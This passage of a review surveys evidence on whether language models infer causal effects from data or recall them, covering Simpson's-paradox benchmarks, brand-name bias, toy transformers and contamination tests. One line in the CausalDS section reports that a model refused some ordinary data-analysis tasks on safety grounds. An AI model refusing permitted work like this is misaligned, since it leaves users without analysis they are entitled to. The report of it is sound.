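The Simpson's-paradox challenge uses data sets with three yes/no variables. In the published example, the variables are a patient's age group, whether they took a drug, and whether they recovered. Age influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. The drug appears to help overall but does harm in each age group. The numbers are new, but textbooks have used similar stories about age and drugs for decades.

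The five versions of the question differ in how many hints they contain. The easiest names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it, and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present. It also asks for confidence intervals and a recommendation. The middle version only says to account for "relevant confounders", and the hardest just asks whether the treatment affects the outcome.

Models answered in two ways. In direct prompting, the model received the whole data set in the prompt and had to analyze it without code. In the code-assisted version, the model saw the column names and the first ten rows, and wrote a Python program. Du and colleagues ran the program and asked the model to interpret the results.

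A reply gets full marks for Simpson's paradox only if it mentions the confounder, correctly describes the effect in the subgroups, and states that the overall comparison is misleading. It gets partial marks if it points out the discrepancy but doesn't adjust for the confounder, and none if it uses only the totals.

The scores in the table are percentages of the available marks. Selection bias is the other challenge in the confounding category. In its published example, two unrelated diseases each put people in hospital, so the diseases appear related among hospital patients.

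| Model | Simpson's paradox, direct | Simpson's paradox, with code | Selection bias, direct | Selection bias, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 47 | 76 | 36 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | 62 | 9 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 37 | 59 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 | 56 | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 47 | 7 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 34 | 7 | 13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 24 | 33 | 9 | 12 |
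| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 22 | 7 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 | 9 | 4 | 7 |

On the two challenges together, o4-mini scored 41% when answering directly and 62% with code. Every model did better on Simpson's paradox than on selection bias, perhaps because Simpson's paradox is more famous. But the selection-bias rubric is also more demanding, since a reply gets full marks only if it states that the two diseases are independent in the whole population and proposes a statistical correction.

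### Reasons for a low score

Direct prompting tests arithmetic as much as causal inference. To compare the drug's results within each age group, a model has to sort more than 500 rows into eight combinations and count the rows in each. Du and colleagues also limited replies to 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), too few to go through the rows one by one. A statistician working without a calculator or scratch paper might also get the numbers wrong.

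The gains from code suggest that much of the stronger models' difficulty was with counting. GPT-4.1's score on Simpson's paradox more than doubled, and o4-mini's rose by 29 points. Some of the gain may have come from the second step, which let the model reason about the question again. But code was much less useful elsewhere. Across all 15 challenges, o4-mini's average rose only from 41% to 43%, and on questions about mediators its score fell from 58% to 50%. Code seems to help most when the task is mainly to compare a few rates, as in Simpson's paradox.

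The weakest models also had trouble writing programs that ran. When Du and colleagues let the models correct programs that crashed, Mistral 7B's average across all challenges rose from 8% to 18%, slightly above its 14% without code. The stronger models gained at most about two points, because their programs seldom crashed.

Averaged over all the challenges, o4-mini's direct score fell as hints were removed, from 61% on the easiest questions to 54%, 48%, 31% and then 18% on the hardest. With code it fell less, from 57% to 33%. The hardest version matters in practice because someone who has never heard of confounding will ask it. But the drop overstates how much worse the models reasoned. An easy question names the confounder and asks about the paradox, so a model can earn marks by repeating those points, while a short question without hints encourages a short reply that omits points the rubric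 rewards.

A model might even identify Simpson's paradox correctly without using the data. The challenge is meant to contain only data sets with a reversal, so "yes" is always the right answer when the question asks whether the paradox is present.

Other rubrics give marks for thorough reporting as well as correct conclusions. In the challenge on estimating causal effects, full marks require a measure of uncertainty, at least one diagnostic check and a discussion of the method's limits. The printed summary of the Simpson's-paradox rubric omits confidence intervals and recommendations, although the easiest question asks for both. But the scores fit a scale of seven points per reply, which suggests that the full rubric is more detailed.

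GPT-4o graded the replies. As a check, three doctoral students in statistics graded 150 of them, and their average marks differed from GPT-4o's by 11% of the maximum score (8% for confounding questions). Du and colleagues consider this close agreement. It is close enough for comparing o4-mini with Mistral 7B, but less reassuring for the direct scores on Simpson's paradox, where the other nine models are within 13 points of each other. Grading errors would partly cancel out over many replies if GPT-4o was sometimes too strict and sometimes too generous, but the published figures give only the size of the differences, not their direction.

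The verdict is only one part of the mark, so o4-mini's 47% on Simpson's paradox is not the share of verdicts it got right. Du and colleagues do not report that share for each model.

### The drink-brand experiment

A small experiment in the same paper gives much more direct evidence of stored associations. Du and colleagues simulated data on people's consumption of a drink and their health, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. They made two data sets of 200 rows each, one in which the drink was beneficial and one in which it was harmful. They presented each data set twice, once calling the drink "HealthPlus" and once "UltraSugar", and asked whether the drink was beneficial or harmful.

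| Name of the drink | True effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the answer suggested by the name every time. The brands are invented, so the models could not have recalled facts about either drink. They must have relied on what they had learned about sugar and about products with healthy-sounding names. The comparison isolates the effect of the name more cleanly than a switch to placeholders does, because both names are meaningful and nothing else changed.

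Claude 3.5 Sonnet always answered "beneficial", so the name did not affect its answers, and apparently the data didn't either. Each of the three models was therefore right in two of the four cases, as expected from guessing.

The experiment has only four cases per model, and the paper mentions no repeated trials. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. If all three models had answered at random, there would be about a 1% chance of at least two of them matching the name in all four cases. But the result is weak evidence of how often names mislead models in general, because the experiment used one story and two names chosen to be extreme.

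It is also unclear whether the models chose the names over the data or relied on the names only because they could not work out the effect from 200 rows. In the second case, using the name might be reasonable, since a drink called UltraSugar probably does contain a lot of sugar. A tester could distinguish these explanations by giving the model the adjusted results instead of the raw rows. If the model still followed the name, it would be ignoring evidence that it could interpret.

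Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, studied the balance between names and data on a larger scale and with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They asked the models to predict numbers from examples, not to infer causes, on 20 real data sets from fields such as engineering and biomedicine. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

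With five examples, meaningful variable names raised the median R² by 0.34. When the researchers attached the same names to the wrong columns, the gain shrank to 0.05. With 100 examples, the correct names added only 0.04. So the models relied on names mainly when they had little data.

Ma and colleagues then tested how models weigh variable names against data, using 25 tasks based on physics formulas. At first, two inputs had the same value in every example, so only their names showed which role each played. (For example, if distance and time are always equal, the speeds alone cannot show which to divide by the other.) The models followed the names, and swapping the two names reversed the relation they predicted. As the researchers replaced more of the examples with ones that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the examples. In four of the five models, this shift was consistent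 with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for combining prior beliefs with new evidence.

Models should use names this way, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not in the drink experiment, where two hundred rows of data should have outweighed a brand name. The newer models may be better at this, but their task was also easier, because each example directly showed a result that contradicted the names. In the drink data, a model had to adjust for two confounders before any contradiction appeared.

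### Questions from textbooks and research papers

Most other benchmarks with data tables use published data. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced QRData in *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?* The benchmark has 411 questions, 269 of them causal. They drew on eight sources. Three are teaching materials, namely two textbooks and the free online course *Causal Inference for the Brave and True*, and the other five are data sets from research papers. When a textbook exercise used a data set, they reused the exercise and its printed solution.

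A model could therefore have read many of the answers. Liu and colleagues checked for this with Min-K% Prob, the method that gave puzzling results for CausalProbe, and concluded that QRData was unlikely to be in the models' training text. Their conclusion may hold for the exact wording, since they wrote some of the questions themselves, but it is less convincing for the underlying examples, which had been freely available online for years.

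GPT-4 did best, answering 58% of all questions correctly when it could run code. On the causal questions, it scored 47% in that setting and 51% with a different style of prompt, compared with 27% for random answers. Graduate students who had taken courses in the subject correctly answered 69% of a sample of the causal questions.

GPT-4 and Gemini Pro answered multiple-choice causal questions more accurately when the data was removed. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 51% to 60%, and Gemini Pro's rose from 45% to 49%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 35% to 25%, but even with the data it did no better than random answers, which would have scored 36%.

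One question asks whether nerve-root damage on the right side of the lower back causes nerve-root damage higher up on the left, or the reverse. Without the data, GPT-4 correctly answered that the two probably arise independently, because they are on different sides and at different levels of the spine. With the data, it calculated how often patients with each condition also had the other, and picked a causal direction by comparing the two percentages. That comparison cannot establish a direction. If 40 patients have the first condition, 60 have the second and 30 have both, the percentages are 75% and 50% whichever condition causes the other, or if neither does.

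In the drink experiment, models followed an association and misread the data, whereas here GPT-4 relied on a faulty calculation instead of the useful knowledge it had. Both results suggest that models from 2023 and 2024 had trouble combining prior knowledge with the data they were given, and Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The comparison is not entirely fair to GPT-4, though, because data alone often cannot settle the direction of causation. The students made 71% of their errors on questions of this type.

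Some of the questions are also defective. *AIRepr* (2025), a framework for checking whether others can reproduce a language model's analysis, removed 18 of QRData's causal questions (about 7%) because the supposed cause and effect were the same item. For example, a question might offer "pain causes pain" as two different options.

Later models have improved on GPT-4's score only slightly. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 61% of QRData correctly, and that the researchers' own 14-billion-parameter model, trained for data analysis, answered 62% correctly. These totals include the statistical questions, so they do not show whether causal inference improved. The defective and undecidable questions may also lower the scores.

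*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) also uses real data. Of its 174 questions, 120 come from research papers and 54 from three textbooks on causal inference. Real studies are messier than simulations and a better guide to actual research, but the correct effect is usually unknown, so the answer key must come from an earlier analysis. If that analysis is online, a model may have been trained on it.

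### Current models on generated data

The most recent evidence comes from *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), which tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on data that a program generates from a new SCM for each problem. A language model writes a story to go with each SCM, and further checks compare the story with the causal graph. The tested models work as *agents*, meaning they can run commands and programs on a computer before answering, but they have no internet access.

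In one problem, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields. An unmeasured variable, how easily water passes through the soil, affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil erodes. The model is asked which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the effect of irrigation on erosion, and it can also reply that the data cannot identify the effect.

The subsidy is an *instrument*, a variable that influences the treatment but affects the outcome only through it. Economists often use instruments to estimate effects despite hidden confounders, by assuming, for example, that irrigation has the same effect on every field. Leban and colleagues judge answers by the causal graph alone, which does not include such an assumption. The most common reasoning error in their tests was to claim that an effect could be determined when it could not, usually because the model relied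 on an instrument. Some of these replies may follow the economists' convention rather than reflect a misunderstanding.

There are two exams, one with 100 tasks modelled on real data sets and a harder one with 200. The table gives results for the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, including deciding whether the question can be answered. The first two columns are averages over three attempts.

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam | Hard exam, right in all three attempts |
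|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 84% | 81% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 73% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 69% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 65% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 65% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 47% | 32% |

Claude Fable 5.1 refused some of the realistic tasks on safety grounds, which lowered its score. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues left out problems that triggered such refusals.

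All twelve models could work out the causal graph from the story. They did so perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts on the realistic exam, and three of the six failures were refusals. The stories describe every causal link, so this mostly tests reading. The models then had difficulty deciding which questions the graph allowed them to answer. According to Leban and colleagues, models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

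The models ranked differently on numerical estimates. GLM 5.3 had the smallest typical error on both exams, although it was well behind GPT-6 Astra on right-or-wrong answers. All the models were overconfident. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow.

The models could have relied on stored causal facts, because Leban and colleagues took some variable names from CauseNet, the database of causal claims that Feng and colleagues also used, and the stories therefore contain recognizable real-world causes. To check whether this mattered, Leban and colleagues changed only the stories and names, keeping the problems the same, and report that the results stayed stable. In the drink experiment, by contrast, changing a name was enough to reverse the answer. However,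 the names in CausalDS were chosen to make plausible stories and would seldom contradict the data so sharply.

The models had to apply their methods to new problems, which is causal inference even if they learned those methods from textbooks. GPT-6 Astra's scores are strong evidence that it can do this in most cases when it has a computer to handle the arithmetic.

CausalDS results are less informative about Simpson's paradox, because the tasks involve diagnosing bias and estimating effects, not explaining why a comparison reverses. Adjusting a table of eight counts for one known confounder is easier than many of these tasks, so a model that can do the harder ones would probably manage it. But no published study appears to give separate Simpson's-paradox scores on simulated data for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or any other current model. CausalPitfalls gives such scores for ten models,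 the newest of which, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025.

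## Models trained on data the experimenter controls

Researchers testing a finished chatbot can't be sure what was in its training data. They can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch on data that a program generates. They then know everything the model has seen and can keep particular causal structures out of the training data to use in the test. A model that answers correctly about one of these structures can't be recalling the answer.

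However, such models are small and their worlds are simple. They can show what a model could learn from a certain kind of data, but not what GPT-5.5 or Claude did learn from the web. They can also still learn shortcuts, because generated data can have patterns of its own, like those RoBERTa apparently learned from Corr2Cause.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a transformer that chose actions instead of words could learn to experiment just by watching an expert do it.

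Each round used a new causal graph with five variables, A to E. The expert first set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and observed the effect on the others. It then received a target variable and chose the intervention that would raise the target most. The transformer learned only by predicting the expert's actions, much as a language model learns by predicting words.

D did not influence E, directly or indirectly, in any of the 1,277 graph structures in the training data. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on D. To raise E, the transformer had to run its own experiments, identify D's effect on E, and set D accordingly. Its reward was close to the maximum. Its choices also matched the expert's significantly more often than those of simpler strategies, such as changing whichever variable was most strongly correlated with the target.

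This success depended on being able to experiment during the test and on having varied training data. Versions that could only observe the variables did much worse, as one would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem. With 428 graph structures in training, the transformer coped less well with new ones, and with 195 it did poorly.

The task was also easier than adjusting for a confounder. After five experiments, the transformer had data on how each variable affected the target, so it did not need to infer anything from confounded data.

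In a second set of tasks, Lampinen and colleagues tested how explanations affect what a system learns. The system had to pick the right object from several that differed in colour, shape and texture. During training, the right object was always unique in all three respects, so the outcomes alone could not show which property mattered. Systems that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the three properties pointed to different objects, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations thus determined which property the systems used, and ordinary text also contains many explanations.

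### Learning causal rules from text

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a 67-million-parameter transformer from scratch to avoid contamination. They used about 175,000 text examples such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." Each example described a chain of three to six variables, whose names were random strings of one to three characters.

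One version of the model was trained only on forward chains, in which each sentence continued from the last. Another was trained on a mixture in which about a quarter of the chains had some arrows randomly reversed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new graphs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Forward chains only | Mixed chains | GPT-4, without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
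| Forward chains, 7 variables | 96 | 99 | 95 |
| Forward chains, 15 variables | 79 | 78 | 89 |
| Fully reversed chains, 6 variables | 20 | 98 | 92 |
| Branching graphs, 5 variables | 72 | 88 | 95 |
| Branching graphs, 12 variables | 62 | 68 | 86 |

The model trained on forward chains did well on chains more than twice as long as any it had seen, but scored 20% on reversed chains, far worse than guessing. It had apparently learned a shortcut like "whatever comes earlier in the text is the cause", which is always true of forward chains.

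The mixed training largely removed this shortcut. The 98% on reversed chains is less impressive than it looks, because Vashishtha and colleagues count about 12,000 such chains in one of their two mixed training sets, even though they also describe them as absent from the training data. The branching graphs are a better test because they were denser than any graph in training. The model's accuracy was 88% on the smallest of these graphs but only 68% on those with 12 variables.

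Both models in the table use rotary encoding, one of several ways to represent word order in a transformer. When the names were 8 to 10 characters long, the mixed-chain model fell to 51%, even on chains of three variables. A version with no encoding of word order scored 100% on the same chains. The names were meaningless from the start, so the drop had nothing to do with recalled facts. A model that does worse after renaming may therefore just have trouble processing unfamiliar strings.

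These questions state every arrow, so the model only has to follow them. Vashishtha and colleagues also taught the small model *d-separation*, a more distinctively causal rule for determining from a graph whether two variables are independent once certain others are held fixed. Statisticians use it to check whether an adjustment blocks every back-door path. The small model scored 70% on branching graphs with 5 variables and 52% on those with 12, while GPT-4 scored close to chance on both.

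A much smaller network can also learn causal structure from data. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports on 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each, trained on sequences in which one variable influenced several others. In their predictions, the effects were independent once the common cause was known, as the causal graph implies. But sequence prediction is an observational task, and a model could do it well without being able to answer questions about interventions.

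### The claim that text-trained models cannot be causal

Zečević and colleagues concluded that language models "cannot be causal", partly because they learn passively from text. Lampinen and colleagues reply that data received passively need not be observational, since someone who only reads a scientific paper still receives experimental results.

They also respond to Pearl's 2018 argument that a system trained on observed data stays at the lowest level of his hierarchy if it makes "no reference to the world outside the data". They suggest that explanations in text could provide that reference.

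Zečević and colleagues accepted that text contains causal facts but expected models only to recite them. The transformer that discovered the influence of D on E was not reciting, because its training data contained no such influence. This is strong evidence against the claim that passive training can only produce recitation.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about chatbots. The transformer imitated an expert that never made a mistake, and Vashishtha and colleagues used only correctly labelled examples, whereas web text is less orderly. They suggest that GPT-4 may have learned to reason about causal graphs from imperfect examples on the web. This is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what those examples were.

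### When the correlation and the effect disagree

Unlike the experiments above, *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) makes models choose between conflicting evidence. It uses artificial worlds in which a correlation and the true effect point in opposite directions. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and its toy models read and write only numbers and symbols.

Each world has between 5 and 12 variables. In the test worlds, X raises Y, but a hidden confounder Z raises X and lowers Y:

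```
X := 0.9·A·tanh(Z) + noise
Y := −0.9·B·tanh(Z) + C·tanh(X) + noise
```

A, B and C set the strength of each influence, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If nobody intervenes, high values of X tend to occur with low values of Y, because both depend on Z. But setting X to a higher value raises Y. The same conflict occurs in Simpson's paradox, where Z would define the subgroups.

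Each prompt contained a few records from one world. Observational records listed the variables as they occurred, and interventional records listed them after X had been set to some value. The model then predicted Y for five settings of X, and Xun fitted a line to the predictions. A rising line counted as the right direction, a falling line as reversed, and a nearly level line as flat.

Xun trained a separate model for each kind of prompt, always with interventional questions. Xun generated new worlds throughout training, all different from the 50 test worlds, so no model could have memorized an answer.

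| Records in the prompt | Parameters | Right | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 25.7 million | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Mixed | 25.7 million | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional | 25.7 million | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Mixed (44 readable answers) | 930 million | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| Interventional | 930 million | 14 | 33 | 3 |

Because Z was hidden, no method could have identified the effect from observational records alone, so the first row does not show that the model reasoned badly. It is still informative that the model usually followed the correlation even though it had been trained only on questions about interventions. Xun had also varied the share of such questions in training from none to all. A higher share made the predicted lines steeper, but no more likely to slope the right way.

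The mixed prompts are more informative because they included results of interventions. The small model still reversed the direction in 19 worlds. Giving it four interventional records instead of two did not change the totals.

Some errors are unavoidable because each record is a single random draw. If X is set to 1 in a case where Z is high, Y may come out low. Xun calculated that even a perfect line-fitter with four interventional records would get the direction wrong 26% of the time. Averaging the predictions over eight fresh sets of records reduces this *noise floor* to 9%, or four or five worlds out of 50. All results in the table use this averaging. Noise alone would produce the small interventional model's 4 reversals, but the counts of 19 and 29 are far higher.

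When Xun then deleted the observational records from the mixed model's prompts, without retraining it, the model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. That is a small sample, but larger tests support the result. When the prompt had four interventional records, the model was right in 31 of 37 worlds with one observational record added, 22 with two, and 17 with four. So it had learned to use interventional records, but the observational ones interfered.

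The results at 930 million parameters are weaker. The larger interventional model was right in only 14 worlds, mostly because its predictions barely changed with X. It was trained for the same number of steps as the small one, which may have been too few, but Xun could not establish the cause. The larger mixed model still reversed the direction much more often than the larger interventional one (32% against 6%), though mostly in different worlds from the small model.

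The small interventional model's score of 41 also needs qualifying, because X raised Y in every training world and a model could have done well by always predicting a rise. Xun tested this possibility on causal graphs from CLadder, converted to the same format. The interventional model got the direction wrong in 24 of the 27 confounding problems where the true effect was negative.

Xun therefore retrained the models on worlds where the effect could be a rise or a fall. On worlds like those in its training, the retrained interventional model predicted slopes in the right direction and about three quarters as steep as the true ones. This is better evidence than the original 41 that a model can learn to infer the direction of an effect from interventional records. But on the CLadder graphs, the interventional model's predictions were still shifted towards a rise. The retrained mixed model's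 predictions hardly changed with X in worlds like those in its training, and on the CLadder graphs they mostly followed the observed correlation.

### Copying the correlation from the prompt

The model in Xun's experiment seems to have given reversed answers because it reported the correlation in the prompt as the effect. This is *copying*, a third way for a model to answer a causal question, besides the usual two of recall and inference. The model could not have recalled the answer, since it had never seen the world, and it did not infer the effect from the interventional records.

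Copying caused only some of the interference, because irrelevant numbers also reduced accuracy somewhat. The mixed model answered correctly in 16 of 33 worlds when the observational records came from the right world, 21 when Xun replaced them with records from a different world, and 25 when they contained only zeros. Only records from the right world caused clearly more reversals than noise would, although the difference between them and those from a different world was not statistically conclusive.

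A model could learn to copy the correlation because it usually has the right sign. Xun points out that this is because few pairs of variables in a random world are confounded.

*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) identifies another reason. In its generated data, each variable is calculated from its causes, but its sign occasionally flips at random. If a variable's effects appear earlier in the text than the variable, they reveal whether its sign flipped. Arpit proves that an ideal predictor that uses this information has a lower training error than one that ignores it, but is worse at predicting the value that the causes alone would produce. Small transformers showed the same pattern. Using effects as clues works well for prediction, just as a doctor uses symptoms to identify a disease. It can fail for questions about interventions, because treating a symptom need not cure the disease.

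On a Simpson's-paradox table, copying means reading the answer from the totals. In the two-unit hospital example, a model that copied would choose unit Q regardless of what the third variable was. That choice would be wrong if the variable was risk on arrival and right if it was complications after treatment.

This affects how to interpret tests that use new tables or new names. Both make recall harder but leave copying as easy as before, since the correlation is still in the prompt. A model can therefore fail on a new table without depending on memory. A table without a reversal can't reveal copying, because the totals and the adjusted rates lead to the same conclusion. Nobody has shown how often current chatbots copy this way, and Xun's toy models are too different from them to provide an estimate.

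### Planting the answers

An experimenter can also measure recall directly by training a model on the answers to some test questions and not others. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this with two existing language models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Nobody outside the companies that made these models knows everything in their original training data, but Singh made up the answers, so that data could not have included them.

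The test had 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible values for a missing setting. The correct value was arbitrary, so a model could not work it out from the task. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. One was trained on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, so every task had one adapter that had been trained on its answer and one that had not. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

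| Model and language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 |

Models trained without the answers did no better than guessing, so the whole gain came from recall. But the gain was modest, even though every answer appeared 64 times in training.

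The gain can't be used to estimate how much recall adds to scores on causal tests, because its size depends on Singh's settings, which reduced the adapters' influence and made the models choose their answers partly at random. The tasks also weren't causal, and the models learned the answers from brief extra training rather than from a large collection of text with the answers scattered through it.

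The gain also persisted after the questions were paraphrased (3.2 to 10.3 points) and after Singh renamed the tables, columns or fields in the task (2.8 to 5.6 points). However, each task kept the code that identified it in training, and that code could still prompt the model to recall the answer, as the original counts could in a disguised kidney-stone table.

The same design would work for Simpson's paradox. A researcher could create several hundred new tables, train one adapter on the verdicts for half of them and another on the rest, and compare the scores. The researcher could also reverse the structure of some tables after training, so that the memorized verdict became wrong, and measure how often a model repeats it despite the evidence in the prompt.
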